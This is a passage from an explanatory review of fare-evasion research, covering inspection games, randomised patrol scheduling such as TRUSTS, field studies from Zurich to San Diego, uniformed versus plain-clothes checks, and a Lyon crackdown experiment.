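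The operator also has to make sure its staff carry out the plan, which is difficult if it sees only the number of people they catch. Ten catches a day could mean that inspectors checked 200 passengers on a line where 5% evade, or 20 passengers on a line where half do. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, concludes that when different levels of checking produce the same number of catches, the authority can get inspectors to do only the lowest. A higher expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum amount of checking the authority can obtain. The result reverses for inspectors who are strongly motivated to fight crime for its own sake.

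### Turning an inspection rate into a patrol

A team of inspectors working to a rate of 2.6% still has to choose which trains to board. If the team follows the same route every day, regular passengers will learn it, and people are bad at inventing random schedules. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) describe a program they wrote to draw up random schedules for the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which checked fares on the city's rail lines. The lines had no gates at the time and carried about 300,000 passengers a day. A consultant had estimated that 6% of them travelled without tickets, at a cost of $5.6 million a year.

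TRUSTS turns the timetable of one line into a graph. Each point is a station at a particular time, such as Union Station at 8:14, and each link is a patrol's possible next action, either riding to the next stop or staying to check people as they leave. The program gives every link a value for the share of passengers that a patrol could check there. It sorts passengers into types by where and when they get on and off, which gives 26,033 types on the Red Line. A passenger buys the $1.50 ticket if the expected fine on her trip exceeds that price. Yin and colleagues set the fine at $100, half the legal maximum, because officers often give warnings.

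There are trillions of possible patrols, too many to list, so TRUSTS treats patrols like water flowing through the graph. It calculates how many patrols, on average, should travel along each link to bring in the most money from tickets and fines combined, with as many patrols leaving each point as arriving there. This makes the problem a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. To get actual patrols, TRUSTS traces a path through the flow, subtracts as much flow as that path can carry, and repeats until none is left. The amount subtracted is the probability of choosing that path. If 0.6 of a patrol rides north from a station at 8:14 and 0.4 stays on the platform, officers ride north on 60% of days, chosen at random.

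The first version had two practical faults. It limited only the average length of a patrol, so some patrols could be too long for a shift if others were very short. It also made officers change trains too often to follow the instructions reliably. Yin and colleagues fixed the first fault by making a separate copy of the graph for each starting time and ending each copy when the shift ended. To fix the second, they recorded each patrol's last action and added a small penalty for every switch. On all four lines, they could cut the average number of switches from between 19 and 27 to below ten while losing only 3% of revenue.

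Correa, Harks and colleagues (2017), in *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks*, dropped the assumption that passengers stick to one route. In their model, the operator spreads a limited amount of checking over the links of a network, and each passenger compares the price of a ticket with the cheapest way of evading, counting both travel time and the expected fine. If a direct trip has two links and inspectors check 2% of passengers on each, the chance of meeting an inspector is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With an €80 penalty, the expected fine is €3.17, so a €2 ticket is cheaper than evading on that route. But if a detour avoids one of those links and adds travel time worth €0.30, evading costs only €1.90.

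Allowing for detours makes the operator's problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Correa and colleagues first solve a simplified version, which gives an upper limit on revenue. They then pick a promising set of links and shift checks from one to another as long as revenue rises. Over 5,600 test cases, based on the Dutch railway, the Amsterdam metro and randomly generated networks, the resulting revenue was within 5% of the upper limit on average. The method produces an inspection probability for each link, and these probabilities still have to be turned into a roster.

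Brotcorne, Escalona and colleagues (2021), in *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach*, point out that a set of inspection probabilities may not match any schedule that inspectors could work. They also criticise TRUSTS for approximating the chance of being checked, which in their view leaves the quality of its schedules unknown. That seems too harsh, because Yin and colleagues compared their four-hour patrols with an upper limit on revenue and found that the patrols reached 96.5% to 99.5% of it. But the comparison covers only those four lines and does not guarantee the same quality elsewhere.

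Escalona, Brotcorne and colleagues (2024), in *Fare inspection patrolling under in-station selective inspection policy*, solve for the probabilities and the roster together. Inspectors stand at station exits and pick passengers at random. The model calculates a passenger's chance of being checked from the number of teams at an exit, the number of people each team can check and the number leaving, without the approximation used in TRUSTS. Some passengers always pay the fare, while opportunists pay the lower of the fare and the expected fine. A linear programme finds how often teams should be at each exit, and a further calculation finds a set of daily schedules, each with its own probability, that reproduces those frequencies. The operator draws one schedule each morning. Escalona and colleagues also simulated many days of draws to see how long the actual frequencies take to settle near the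 planned ones.

### Simulated passengers and real ones

All the reductions in evasion reported for these systems come from simulations. In the TRUSTS simulations, a single patrol working seven hours a day cut the share of passengers who clearly preferred to evade to 6.8% on the Red Line and 0.01% on the Gold and Green Lines. These passengers faced an expected fine below $1.30. Almost half of Red Line passengers faced an expected fine between $1.30 and $1.70. Yin and colleagues counted them as indifferent, although a strictly rational passenger would evade whenever the expected fine was below $1.50.

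A bigger problem is that the simulations assume a patrol can check ten passengers a minute. In the first trial, on two days in January 2012, one patrol checked 851 people in just under eight hours and cited 41 of them. That is about 1.8 checks a minute, including the time spent writing citations and arresting three people wanted for or suspected of serious crimes. At that speed, a four-hour patrol would check about 0.3% of the Red Line's 150,000 daily passengers, and the average expected fine would be about 28 cents, far below the fare.

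The trials also showed that fixed schedules break down easily. An officer who stops to write a citation misses the next train and can no longer follow the rest of the day's plan. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues replaced the fixed list of trains with instructions for every station and time, which officers could check on a smartphone after a delay. In their simulation of the Red Line, even a 5% chance of delay at each step raised evasion from 11% to 74% of passengers if officers gave up the schedule after an interruption, but evasion hardly rose with the new instructions.

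They then tested the new schedules on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. A team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day, using the computed schedules on 11 days and purely random schedules, in which each possible move was equally likely, on the other ten. Nobody told the officers which kind they had. The officers could leave a schedule they thought was unproductive, and did so on eight of the ten days with purely random schedules but never with the computed ones.

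| Average per 30 minutes | Computed schedules | Purely random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Passengers caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Caught, as a share of those checked | 16.0% | 15.7% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, hardly differs between the columns, so almost all of the improvement came from checking more passengers. The computed schedules sent officers to busier trains and stations, where they could check 59% more people, but not to places where a larger share of passengers evaded. That is useful to an operator, but simply sending officers to the crowds might have worked as well. Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test such a rule, though they argue that it would become predictable in the long run.

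The experiment also did not measure deterrence. The number of evaders caught is an awkward measure of success for a system meant to persuade people to pay, because a system that worked perfectly would catch nobody. Delle Fave and colleagues also acknowledge that two hours of patrols a day for a few weeks gave passengers little chance to learn the new odds of being checked. They proposed a controlled experiment lasting about a year to see how passengers respond, but noted that security agencies usually prefer to avoid long experiments.

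### Two levels of evasion with the same inspectors

In the inspection game, more evasion makes checking more worthwhile, which pulls the system back towards a single equilibrium. Boyd faults other models for ignoring the time inspectors spend writing penalties, which has the opposite effect. When more people evade, inspectors spend more time on penalties and make fewer checks, which encourages further evasion. If this effect is strong enough, the same number of inspectors can be consistent with either low or high evasion. Boyd's argument comes from his 1986 paper on tax inspectors, which research on fare evasion had never cited.

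In an invented example, one inspector covers a line with 6,000 passengers an hour. A check takes 15 seconds, and writing a penalty takes another five minutes. 70% of passengers always pay, 2% always evade, and the other 28% evade whenever the inspection rate is below 2.5%.

If only 2% are evading, issuing penalties adds an average of six seconds to each check. The inspector can then check 171 passengers an hour, or 2.9% of all passengers, so the 28% keep paying. If 30% are evading, issuing penalties adds a minute and a half to each check, and the inspector reaches only 34 passengers an hour, or 0.6%. The 28% then keep evading, and either situation can last indefinitely.

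A temporary shock can move the line from one to the other. If illness halves the inspector's hours for a month, the inspection rate drops to 1.4%, the 28% stop paying, and evasion stays high after the inspector returns. Bringing evasion back down takes five inspectors, who together check 171 passengers an hour even when 30% are evading. Once the 28% start paying again, four of the five can move to another line. Boyd therefore suggests that operators periodically concentrate their inspectors instead of spreading them thinly all year.

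His argument is theoretical, and field data are needed to show whether a real crackdown has a lasting effect. Penalties do take time in practice. In the Blue Line experiment, writing citations and helping passengers put the officers behind schedule 34 times in 21 days, by an average of 12 minutes. The effect depends on how long each penalty takes. If a penalty in the example took 20 seconds instead of five minutes, one inspector could check 171 passengers an hour even with 30% of them evading, and the line could not get stuck at high evasion.

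## Do more inspections or higher fines reduce evasion?

In Boyd's example, 28% of passengers start paying once inspectors check enough of them. Field studies can test whether real passengers respond this way, although most rely on changes that operators made for their own reasons. Zurich made one of the largest such changes when it began checking nearly all evening passengers.

### Every evening train in Zurich

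The suburban trains around Zurich had run without attendants since 1993, with only occasional ticket checks. In June 2003, because of safety concerns, attendants returned to virtually all trains after 9 p.m. and checked every passenger. Killias, Scheidegger and Nordenson (2009), in *Effects of Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, found that evasion on these trains fell substantially and stayed lower. It also fell at other times of day, which the programme did not cover.

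Daytime evasion may have fallen because many people travel at both times. A commuter who can no longer ride home free in the evening may buy a monthly pass, which also covers her trip to work. Other passengers may have heard about the attendants without learning that they worked only at night.

The study also tracked evasion as the amount of checking changed, and found that more checks reduced evasion up to a certain level, beyond which further checks made no difference. Some people seem not to respond to a growing threat of being caught. Killias and colleagues therefore expect checks to work best when operators concentrate them on critical hours and areas.

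Although described as a field experiment, the study is a quasi-experiment, because attendants were not assigned to trains at random. All evening trains changed at once, so only daytime trains were left for comparison, and evasion fell on those too. The evening checks may have also reduced daytime evasion, or something else may have been reducing evasion across the whole network.

Three members of the cantonal parliament proposed a better test in May 2004: putting attendants on every train of a single line and measuring the effect on evasion, vandalism and costs. The canton's government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) recommended rejecting the idea in *Postulat (Versuchsweise Einführung von Kondukteuren auf der Zürcher S-Bahn)* (2004). It had calculated that attendants on all trains at all hours would cost CHF 80 million to 90 million a year, even after federal subsidies and savings on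 spot checks, cleaning and vandalism. That figure excluded income from extra ticket sales, but the government thought no single measure could raise enough to cover the cost.

The evening attendant scheme ran until the end of 2010, when it accounted for almost half the cost of the network's security organisation. The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Anfrage (Unbegleitete S-Bahnen ab Januar 2011)* (2010) gives the reasons for ending it. Passengers could easily avoid a team of two, especially on double-deck trains, and losses from ticketless travel had risen to CHF 30–40 million a year. From January 2011, larger teams checked selected evening trains, and the operator spent about a third more hours on ticket checks.

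Rising losses do not fit well with a lasting fall in evasion. But losses in francs also grow when fares or passenger numbers rise, even if the share of passengers who evade stays the same.

The Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Anfrage (Sicherheitspatrouillen im ZVV)* (2012) reports that after the attendants left, the operator's projections showed no change in the trend in ticketless passengers, although evening ridership was growing twice as fast as daytime ridership. This would be expected if the attendants had been checking more people than deterrence required. However, the larger teams may have made up for the missing attendants, and the government was defending its own decision with only about a year of data.

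### Fewer checks in Edmonton

In 2005 the transit operator in Edmonton, Canada, moved security staff from light rail to buses, so rail passengers faced fewer checks. If every check deterred the same number of people, evasion on the trains should have risen. *Fare inspection in proof-of-payment transit networks* (Barabino, Carra and Currie, 2024), a review of research on inspections, lists the Edmonton study among those that found no clear correlation between inspection and evasion.

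The Zurich and Edmonton findings are compatible if Edmonton still had enough checks after 2005 to deter the people who respond to them. Suppose 2% of passengers never pay, another 5% evade whenever inspectors check fewer than 2.5% of passengers, and the rest always pay. Raising the inspection rate from 1% to 90%, roughly as Zurich did in the evenings, cuts evasion from 7% to 2%. Lowering it from 10% to 5% changes nothing, because both rates are above 2.5%. The findings conflict if Edmonton's checks fell below the level needed to deter those people and evasion did not rise.

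The Edmonton study is the weaker evidence of the two. It could have found no correlation because passengers ignore inspectors, but also because its data were poor, and fewer checks make the data poorer. Barabino and colleagues also cite the study for the view that potential evaders care more about being caught than about the size of the fine. This would be odd if evaders did not respond to checks at all.

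### Inspections and fares in Santiago

Evasion is far more common on buses in Santiago, Chile. In *Fare evasion in public transport*, Troncoso and de Grange (2017) studied how it moved with fares, inspections and unemployment, using cointegration, a statistical method that looks for a stable long-run relationship between quantities that each drift over time. With evasion at about 28%, they estimated that 10% more inspections would lower it by 0.8 percentage points and that a 10% higher fare would raise it by 2 percentage points.

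On these figures, an operator that raises fares by 10% needs about 25% more inspections to keep evasion at 28%. Without the extra inspections, evasion rises to 30% and fare revenue grows by about 7% rather than 10%, even if nobody stops travelling.

The effect of fares fits the break-even formula. It does not refute the inspection game, in which a higher fare leaves evasion unchanged, because the Santiago estimate measures how passengers respond to higher fares when inspections stay the same.

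The effect of inspections is less certain. If managers send out more inspectors when evasion is rising, inspections will look less effective in the data than they are, and a long-run relationship alone doesn't establish the direction of cause and effect. Other influences may also distort the figures. Troncoso and de Grange were surprised to find that evasion fell when unemployment rose. They suggest that people at risk of losing their jobs are more likely to evade, and that they take fewer buses when they are out of work.

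Porath and Galilea (2020), in *Temporal analysis of fare evasion in Transantiago*, added political conditions to a similar analysis of the same bus system. They too found that inspections reduced evasion and higher fares increased it. Evasion also rose when approval of the government and trust in institutions fell, and high evasion in one period tended to carry over into the next. If trust in the government was falling while fares were rising, a model that left out trust would overstate how much the fares increased evasion.

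Studies of individual buses and stops suggest where inspectors might be most useful. *What is behind fare evasion in urban bus systems?* found that evasion in Santiago was higher when buses were fuller, when more people used the same door, and when more boarded at the rear. In *Decreasing fare evasion without fines?*, Guarda, Galilea and colleagues (2016) included the level of inspection in a similar model and concluded that inspections could be worth their cost even if evaders were not fined, presumably because people are more likely to pay when an inspector is watching.

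Currie and Delbosc found that doubling the share of passengers checked on Melbourne's trams would cut evasion by about a third, according to a 2024 review by Barabino and colleagues. If the Santiago estimate held for an increase that large, doubling inspections there would cut evasion from 28% to 20%, a 29% reduction. The similarity is encouraging, but both estimates come from models, not from a trial in which an operator doubled its checks.

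### The penalty announced and the penalty paid

There is less research on the size of fines. Britain's transport department estimated in 2005 that evasion in Greater London was 3% where a penalty fare applied and 8% where it did not. But the two areas may have differed in other ways, and another London study found that a penalty fare scheme never became an effective deterrent.

A penalty also has to be imposed and collected. In 2003, Dutch railways estimated that passengers made 5.4 million trips without a valid ticket. Inspectors imposed a surcharge on 1.6 million of these trips, and a million passengers paid it on the spot. The other 600,000 received a form allowing them to pay later, but two-thirds of these surcharges went unpaid. Overall, 22% of trips without a valid ticket led to a payment.

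The railway then tested whether a more serious threat would make people pay, in the controlled debt-collection experiment mentioned earlier. The experiment ran from April 2003 to April 2005 in the Amsterdam and Dordrecht regions and excluded chronic evaders (anyone with ten or more forms in the previous year). The railway assigned people who had not paid on the train alternately to two procedures, which is nearly as good as assigning them at random. Both procedures began with a bill and a reminder.

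Under the usual procedure, a debt collection agency then asked for the money. The railway sought prosecution only after at least five unpaid forms in a year, and on average after nine. Under the new procedure, the justice ministry's fine collection agency took over and threatened prosecution and a criminal record for a single unpaid form. In principle, this made punishment more certain and more severe.

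The ministry's agency had expected to collect about 25% of the penalties. It collected 890 of 12,421, or 7.2%, while the ordinary debt collectors recovered 1,335 of 12,318, or 10.8%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, although the two did not receive identical cases. The debt collectors initially received no more than two forms per person, which made their task easier. But the ministry's agency received only cases in which the railway had verified the person's address, and this probably helped it more than the two-form limit helped the debt collectors.

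For a €2 ticket and an €80 penalty, the break-even detection probability would rise from 2.5% to 23% if passengers in this group expected to pay 10.8% of their penalties, and to 35% if they expected to pay 7.2%.

These passengers may have ignored the threat because they had no money, did not read official letters or knew how slow the courts were. In July 2005, 88% of the evasion cases that prosecutors had registered a year earlier were still unresolved. The trial measured payment and did not test whether either procedure reduced evasion, but inspectors interviewed at the time had not noticed any change in evaders' behaviour.

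A change in the penalty during the trial fits the same pattern. After the railway introduced a standard €35 penalty, fewer passengers paid on the train, but the number of deferred payment forms did not fall. The higher price may have deterred people who expected to pay it and had little effect on those who did not. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so it is much weaker evidence than the collection trial.

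It is also unclear whether being fined deters a passenger from evading again. The 2024 review by Barabino and colleagues cites research in Lyon in which passengers who had already been fined behaved more honestly in a laboratory task. However, Barabino and Ventura, in *Comparing fare evasion severity by econometric and artificial intelligence models*, report that previous violations were the strongest predictor of serious evasion among bus passengers surveyed in Cagliari, Italy. But frequent evaders are caught more often, so they would have more fines even if each fine made them evade a little less.

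An operator could also try telling passengers about the risk. Celse and Grolleau (2023), in *Fare evasion and information provision*, tested this in a survey experiment in France. They told participants about either the fine or the inspection rate, presented as a minimum, a maximum, an average or a range, and then asked about their intentions to travel without a valid ticket. Neither the content nor the presentation affected their intentions. The main predictor was how common participants thought evasion was.

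Inspections or fines may still reduce evasion, because the experiment changed what people read, not how often they met an inspector, and measured what they said they would do. The finding about other people's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because Celse and Grolleau did not assign participants' beliefs about how common evasion is. Believing that everybody evades may make people more willing to do it, but people who already evade may also like to think that everybody does.

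None of these transit studies varied the chance of detection and the size of the fine separately, so they don't show how many extra inspections would have the same effect as a higher fine. Traffic cameras provide better evidence on how the likelihood and severity of punishment matter. The transit evidence suggests that raising a fine is a poor substitute for collecting it, which is another practical objection to very high fines.

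### How many inspections are worth paying for?

Even if inspections work, an operator has to decide how many to carry out. In the 1989 model by Boyd and his co-authors, some passengers always pay, some never do, and opportunists compare the fare with the fine they expect. Several Italian studies have extended this model and applied it to a bus company.

To find the inspection rate that leaves the company with the most money, researchers first interview passengers about how likely they think a check is. They use the answers to calculate how many passengers would evade at each inspection rate. Then, for each rate, they add up fares and fines and subtract the cost of inspectors.

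A simplified version of the calculation uses the symbols introduced earlier. If inspectors check a share *p* of passengers, a share *e*(*p*) evades, evaders pay a share *c* of their penalties, and each check costs *k*, the company earns per passenger

*t*[1 − *e*(*p*)] + *p* × *e*(*p*) × *c* × *F* − *kp*

The first term is income from fares, the second is income from fines, and the third is the cost of checking. The table applies the formula to 1,000 passengers, with a €2 fare, an €80 penalty that half of evaders pay, and checks that cost €2.50 each. The evasion rates, measured as shares of all trips, are invented.

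| Inspection rate | Evasion rate | Fares | Fines collected | Cost of checks | Income after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | €1,760 | €48 | €25 | €1,783 |
| 2% | 8% | €1,840 | €64 | €50 | €1,854 |
| 3% | 6% | €1,880 | €72 | €75 | €1,877 |
| 4% | 5% | €1,900 | €80 | €100 | €1,880 |
| 5% | 4.5% | €1,910 | €90 | €125 | €1,875 |

Of these five inspection rates, 4% is the most profitable. The company stops there even though 5% of passengers are still evading, because the next ten checks would cost €25 and bring in only €20. If it collected no fines and passengers behaved the same way, the most profitable rate would be 3%, and checks would still pay for themselves through extra ticket sales, as Guarda and colleagues found in Santiago.

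The first Italian estimate was somewhat higher than the later ones. Barabino, Salis and Useli (2013), in *A modified model to curb fare evasion and enforce compliance*, used 98 days of checks and 3,659 interviews, and put the best inspection rate at 4.5%. Barabino, Salis and Useli (2014), in *Fare evasion in proof-of-payment transit systems*, let passengers' beliefs change with the number of inspectors and allowed for evaders whom inspectors catch but cannot fine. With three years of data, the best rate in this version was 3.8% of passengers.

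A 2019 version, which used six years of data including 57,256 inspections at stops and 21,827 interviews, produced a range of 3.4% to 4.0%. Its equations imply that adding inspectors eventually has little effect on evasion, similar to the threshold in Zurich.

Other transit systems should not copy this inspection rate without new data, because it depends on local fares, fines and wages, and on what passengers in one Italian city believed about inspections. The researchers used interviews to infer how evasion would respond, rather than varying the inspection rate and measuring the effect. In a later analysis of survey data from Cagliari, Barabino and Ventura report that passengers' perception of inspections had little influence on serious evasion. If so, the model may overstate how much extra inspections reduce evasion.

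Profit may also be the wrong goal for a public service. The calculation counts an €80 fine as income whether it comes from a wealthy passenger who risked being caught or from someone who then cannot buy food. It leaves out the courts' costs, the trips people give up because they can neither afford a ticket nor risk a fine, and the value of passengers feeling safer at night, which was the main reason for the attendants in Zurich.

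### Who pays the fines?

Some of the most frequent evaders have very little money. Among the 100 people who received the most deferred payment forms on Dutch railways in 2003, 70% were dependent on drugs or alcohol, and each had received between 107 and 356 forms. In Melbourne, habitual evaders made up 8% of evaders but caused 68% of the lost revenue, according to Barabino and colleagues' 2024 review. Getting habitual evaders to pay would recover much of the lost revenue, but ordinary fines seem to work least on them.

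The Dutch railway banned 27 chronic evaders from trains and supervised them closely. Only four continued to travel without a ticket, although there were signs that some of the problem had moved elsewhere. The group was too small to show how well this would work on a whole network.

Inspectors' choices also affect who is fined. Barabino and colleagues warn that targeting groups with high evasion rates can mean singling out students, the unemployed and people on low incomes. They also cite an experiment in which Black and white testers boarded buses without money for a ticket, and drivers were twice as willing to let the white testers ride free. The drivers were not ticket inspectors, but the result shows how discretion can lead to unequal treatment for the same offence. Checking everyone on a randomly chosen bus leaves less room for this, though inspectors may still choose between a warning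 and a fine.

Late fees widen the gap between passengers who can pay a fine promptly and those who can't. In 2020, a fare evasion fine in San Diego was $75, but court fees could raise it to $382.50 if it went unpaid, according to METRO Magazine. A passenger without savings could end up owing the higher amount in a criminal court. The San Diego Reader reported that almost 66% of the city's transit passengers had low incomes.

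The board of the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), the city's transit operator, responded with a diversion scheme that let people resolve a citation without going to court. Voice of San Diego reported that the scheme cut the fine to $25 for anyone who paid within 120 days and offered community service as an alternative. Passengers without a ticket could also get off and buy one.

Four years later, the board reversed part of this policy. Axios' *MTS cracks down on fare evasion* (2024) reports that officials blamed the policy for a rise in evasion from less than 3% in 2021 to over 30% in 2024. They said passengers had learned that they could wait for an inspector and then pay the $2.50 fare. MTS (2024) announced that its staff would issue citations immediately from February 2025.

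In October 2026, the board changed direction again, approving an administrative process that will keep eligible cases out of the criminal courts, cap penalties at $125 and offer flexible ways to pay (Roman, 2026, *San Diego MTS Approves New Fare Evasion Penalty Program*). The table shows the break-even detection probability under each rule for a $2.50 fare, assuming that evaders pay the full penalty.

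| Rule in San Diego | Cost of being caught | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in 2020, paid on time | $75 | 3.3% |
| Fine in 2020, with maximum court fees | $382.50 | 0.7% |
| Buying a ticket when caught, until January 2025 | $2.50 | 100% |
| Citation from February 2025, diversion completed | $25 | 10% |
| Citation from February 2025, diversion not completed | $192 | 1.3% |
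| Maximum under the process approved in October 2026 | $125 | 2.0% |

If passengers caught without a ticket pay no more than the fare, evasion saves them money unless inspectors check everyone, so a rule like this very likely encourages some evasion. But it probably does not explain the whole increase in San Diego. The scheme began in September 2020, but Axios dates the sharp rise in evasion from 2022. Passengers may have needed time to learn the rule, but travel was also recovering from the pandemic, and without a comparison group the two effects cannot be separated.

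The case for administrative penalties is that they can deter people without giving them a criminal record over a $2.50 fare. A cap also stops the debt from growing just because someone is poor. The Dutch trial supports this approach, since the threat of prosecution brought in less money than ordinary debt collection. But the trial compared ways of collecting a debt, not whole systems of punishment, so San Diego's new process still needs its own evaluation.

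Administrative penalties can be strict. The MTA, which runs New York's subway and buses, can recover unpaid civil fines from people's state tax refunds. This makes payment more certain from anyone due a refund, but it may take money that a poor household was counting on. San Francisco makes more allowance for hardship. Passengers with low incomes may get a discount on their fines, and homeless people may have them dismissed, according to the San Francisco Treasurer's *Can’t afford to pay your Muni fare evasion ticket?* (2026).

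Operators reply that leniency also costs money. KPBS (2020) reported that MTS staff expected to lose close to $1 million a year for each percentage point rise in evasion. If that held for the whole increase from 3% to 30%, MTS would lose about $27 million a year, which might otherwise pay for services that poor passengers use. Operators can also argue that fines are fair to people who buy tickets, some of whom are poor themselves.

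This is a good argument for a penalty that evaders expect to pay, but it does not show that the penalty has to be criminal or as high as $192. San Francisco plans to add fare inspectors to encourage payment and protect bus and tram services from budget cuts, while passengers on low incomes can still apply to have their fines reduced.

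## Should checks be visible, announced or concentrated?

An operator can put its inspectors in uniform or plain clothes, announce checks or not, and spread them through the year or concentrate them in short periods. Even if the number of checks is the same, these choices affect how likely passengers think another check is.

### What passengers show and what operators show

In a proof-of-payment system, passengers show that they have paid by stamping a paper ticket or holding a card to a reader that beeps. Operators use uniforms, notices and published figures to make it known that they check.

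Under proof of payment, as Barabino and colleagues define it, passengers must validate their ticket by stamping or tapping it before they travel. Without this step, a passenger could carry the same unused ticket for months until an inspector asked for it. Their 2024 review describes "strategic" evaders in Santiago who still try this, keeping a ticket ready to tap if an inspector gets on. A uniformed inspector gives them time to tap, but one in plain clothes may not.

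A beep also lets people nearby hear that someone has paid, which could matter to passengers who care what others think of them. In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, an experiment with public transport passengers, fare dodgers who cared about their social image cheated less when the experimenter could verify what they had done. Other passengers can't verify as much as the experimenter could, so a beep may have a weaker effect.

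The card reader's beep helps distinguish paying passengers from fare evaders only if those who have paid validate. Lyon's transit network, TCL (2026), requires pass holders to validate like everyone else, partly so that it can measure ridership. Some don't, so a passenger who walks past the reader without validating may have a pass.

### Uniforms or plain clothes?

Suppose ten passengers on a tram would travel without paying if they saw no inspector. A plain-clothes team that checks everybody catches all ten. If the team is in uniform, six of them might buy a ticket on their phones or wait for the next tram, and the team catches the other four. A manager who judges inspectors by how many evaders they catch will choose plain clothes, but uniforms may be better if the aim is to get more people to pay, depending on how many of the six buy a ticket.

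Wallimann and colleagues compared how many passengers inspectors catch in plain clothes and in uniform. From PostAuto's inspection records for 2025, they calculated the number of passengers caught per hour of inspectors' time for each line, month and time of day. Plain-clothes checks account for 19,882 of these observations and uniformed checks for only 1,466, although one sentence of the paper swaps the two labels. Inspectors caught 0.61 passengers an hour in plain clothes and 0.41 in uniform.

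These averages can't be compared fairly, because PostAuto used uniforms more often on lines through larger municipalities with more pass holders. Wallimann and colleagues therefore used a causal forest, a method that makes many comparisons between similar cases and averages them. Each "tree" in the forest divides the observations into groups, such as lines through small towns with few pass holders, so that the effect of the uniform differs as much as possible between groups. It then compares uniformed with plain-clothes checks within each group. It uses one part of the data to form the groups and another to measure the effect, because a group that stood out by chance would otherwise exaggerate the effect. The forest took account of 71 characteristics, including the hours inspectors had spent on the line in the previous month.

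The uniform reduced detections by 0.156 an hour, about 26% of the overall average of 0.6. Allowing for the margin of error, the reduction was between about 0.10 and 0.21 an hour.

Wallimann and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of passengers checked per hour, so slower work probably doesn't explain why uniformed inspectors caught fewer evaders. They suggest that the uniform deterred evasion immediately, as passengers who saw it either bought a ticket or avoided the inspector. Only buying a ticket brings in a fare, and the data cannot separate the two responses. If all the evaders missing from the uniformed checks had got off the bus, the number of passengers checked would have fallen by only 0.156 an hour, far too little for the test to detect.

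At the usual surcharge of CHF 90 to 100, each hour in uniform costs PostAuto about CHF 14 to 16 in lost penalties. The uniform would make up for this if it led passengers to buy about three extra tickets that day or later, at an assumed CHF 5 each. The study can't show whether it does, because it measures how many people are caught, not how many evade.

The same limit applies to the study's advice on when to use each kind of check. Wallimann and colleagues looked for a simple rule to maximise detections, and the one they found assigns plain clothes to 91.8% of observations. It assigns uniforms to lines with few foreign residents and larger populations, and to lines with more foreign residents and over 50 hours of inspection in the previous month. Passengers on heavily checked lines may already expect inspectors, so a uniform warns off fewer additional evaders. But the case for these exceptions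 is weak even as a way to catch people. When Wallimann and colleagues divided the observations into five groups by the estimated effect of the uniform, uniforms did not raise average detections in any group.

Inspectors can also be visible without leaving passengers a way out. In PostAuto's joint operations, several inspectors cover every door of a vehicle or every exit of a station. These operations caught 0.072 fewer evaders per inspector-hour than ordinary checks, but that figure includes the time inspectors spent waiting at doors, and the operations may still deter more people than ordinary checks do.

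In December 2016, inspectors at a bus company in Münster, Germany, switched from uniforms to ordinary clothes. Keuchel and Swertz (2018), in *Effects of Ticket Inspection Levels*, analysed 76,416 inspections from before and after the switch, allowing for team size, time of day and changes in the amount of checking. The share of passengers found without a valid ticket, including those who validated one only during the check, was 1.9 times as high when inspectors wore plain clothes. The share who had forgotten a season ticket fell by half.

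Keuchel and Swertz suggest that occasional passengers no longer recognised the inspectors, while regular passengers heard about the change and took more care to bring their tickets. Inspectors may also have started recording some forgotten tickets as invalid. But forgotten tickets accounted for only about 0.2% of passengers checked in 2016, too few to explain much of the increase.

The evidence from Münster is weaker than that from PostAuto, because the whole company changed what its inspectors wore at the same time and a contractor took over the inspections seven months later. It does show how such a change can distort the recorded evasion rate, which rose from 2.0% of passengers checked in 2016 to 3.2% in 2017.

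In Lyon, inspectors check about 15,000 passengers a day, and an independent firm surveys a random sample of about 57,000 a year. Egu and Bonnel (2019), in *Peut-on mesurer la fraude sans enquête ?*, found that the inspectors' records consistently understated irregular travel and were a poor guide to which lines and days were worst. Wallimann and colleagues attribute the gap to passengers avoiding visible inspectors. That is plausible, but inspectors' choices about where to go and what to record could also explain it. Egu and Bonnel compared sources of data and did not compare uniformed inspectors with plain-clothes ones.

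Egu and Bonnel had more success comparing the number of validations with passenger counts at the doors. This method overstated irregular travel on buses and trams but matched the survey's differences between lines and days well. Even so, *Can we estimate accurately fare evasion without a survey?* (2020) concludes that such counts will probably not replace surveys completely.

### Sixty days of tickets in Lyon

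Crackdowns are hard to evaluate on a real network because operators rarely run the same number of checks in a different pattern for comparison. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (*The Efficiency of Crackdowns*, 2017) made that comparison in a lab-in-the-field experiment with 279 passengers in Lyon. They recruited most outside the main railway station as they got off buses and trams, and 35 at the office where people pay their fines. The recruiters wore no uniforms, so that nobody would mistake them for inspectors, and turned away monthly pass holders.

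On each of 60 successive "days", participants used a tablet to choose whether to buy a bus ticket for €1.70, the real price in Lyon at the time. Anyone caught without one paid a €10 fine plus the fare. Three randomly drawn days could count towards participants' earnings, which they received in shopping vouchers. All participants faced 12 checks, without being told how many there would be.

Being caught cost €11.70 in total, so the break-even detection probability was 1.70/11.70, or 14.53%. There were 12 checks in 60 days, a rate of 20%, so evading cost an average of €2.34 a day, more than the €1.70 ticket. A risk-neutral participant who knew the rate would have bought a ticket every day. Participants had to guess the rate, and they evaded on 34% of days.

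The eight groups differed in when the checks came and whether the researchers announced them. In the announced versions, participants learned each day, before deciding, whether there would be a check. The table gives the evasion rate as a share of all simulated trips. Revenue includes fares and fines.

| Pattern of the 12 checks | Evasion rate | Estimated difference from unannounced random checks | Revenue per trip |
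|---|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 28% | – | €1.79 |
| Random, then a six-day crackdown | 29% | +2.0 points | €1.76 |
| Six-day crackdown, then random | 25% | −0.6 points | €1.74 |
| Two six-day crackdowns | 36% | +10.1 points | €1.59 |
| One 12-day crackdown, early | 38% | +15.7 points | €1.44 |
| One 12-day crackdown, late | 32% | +10.1 points | €1.37 |
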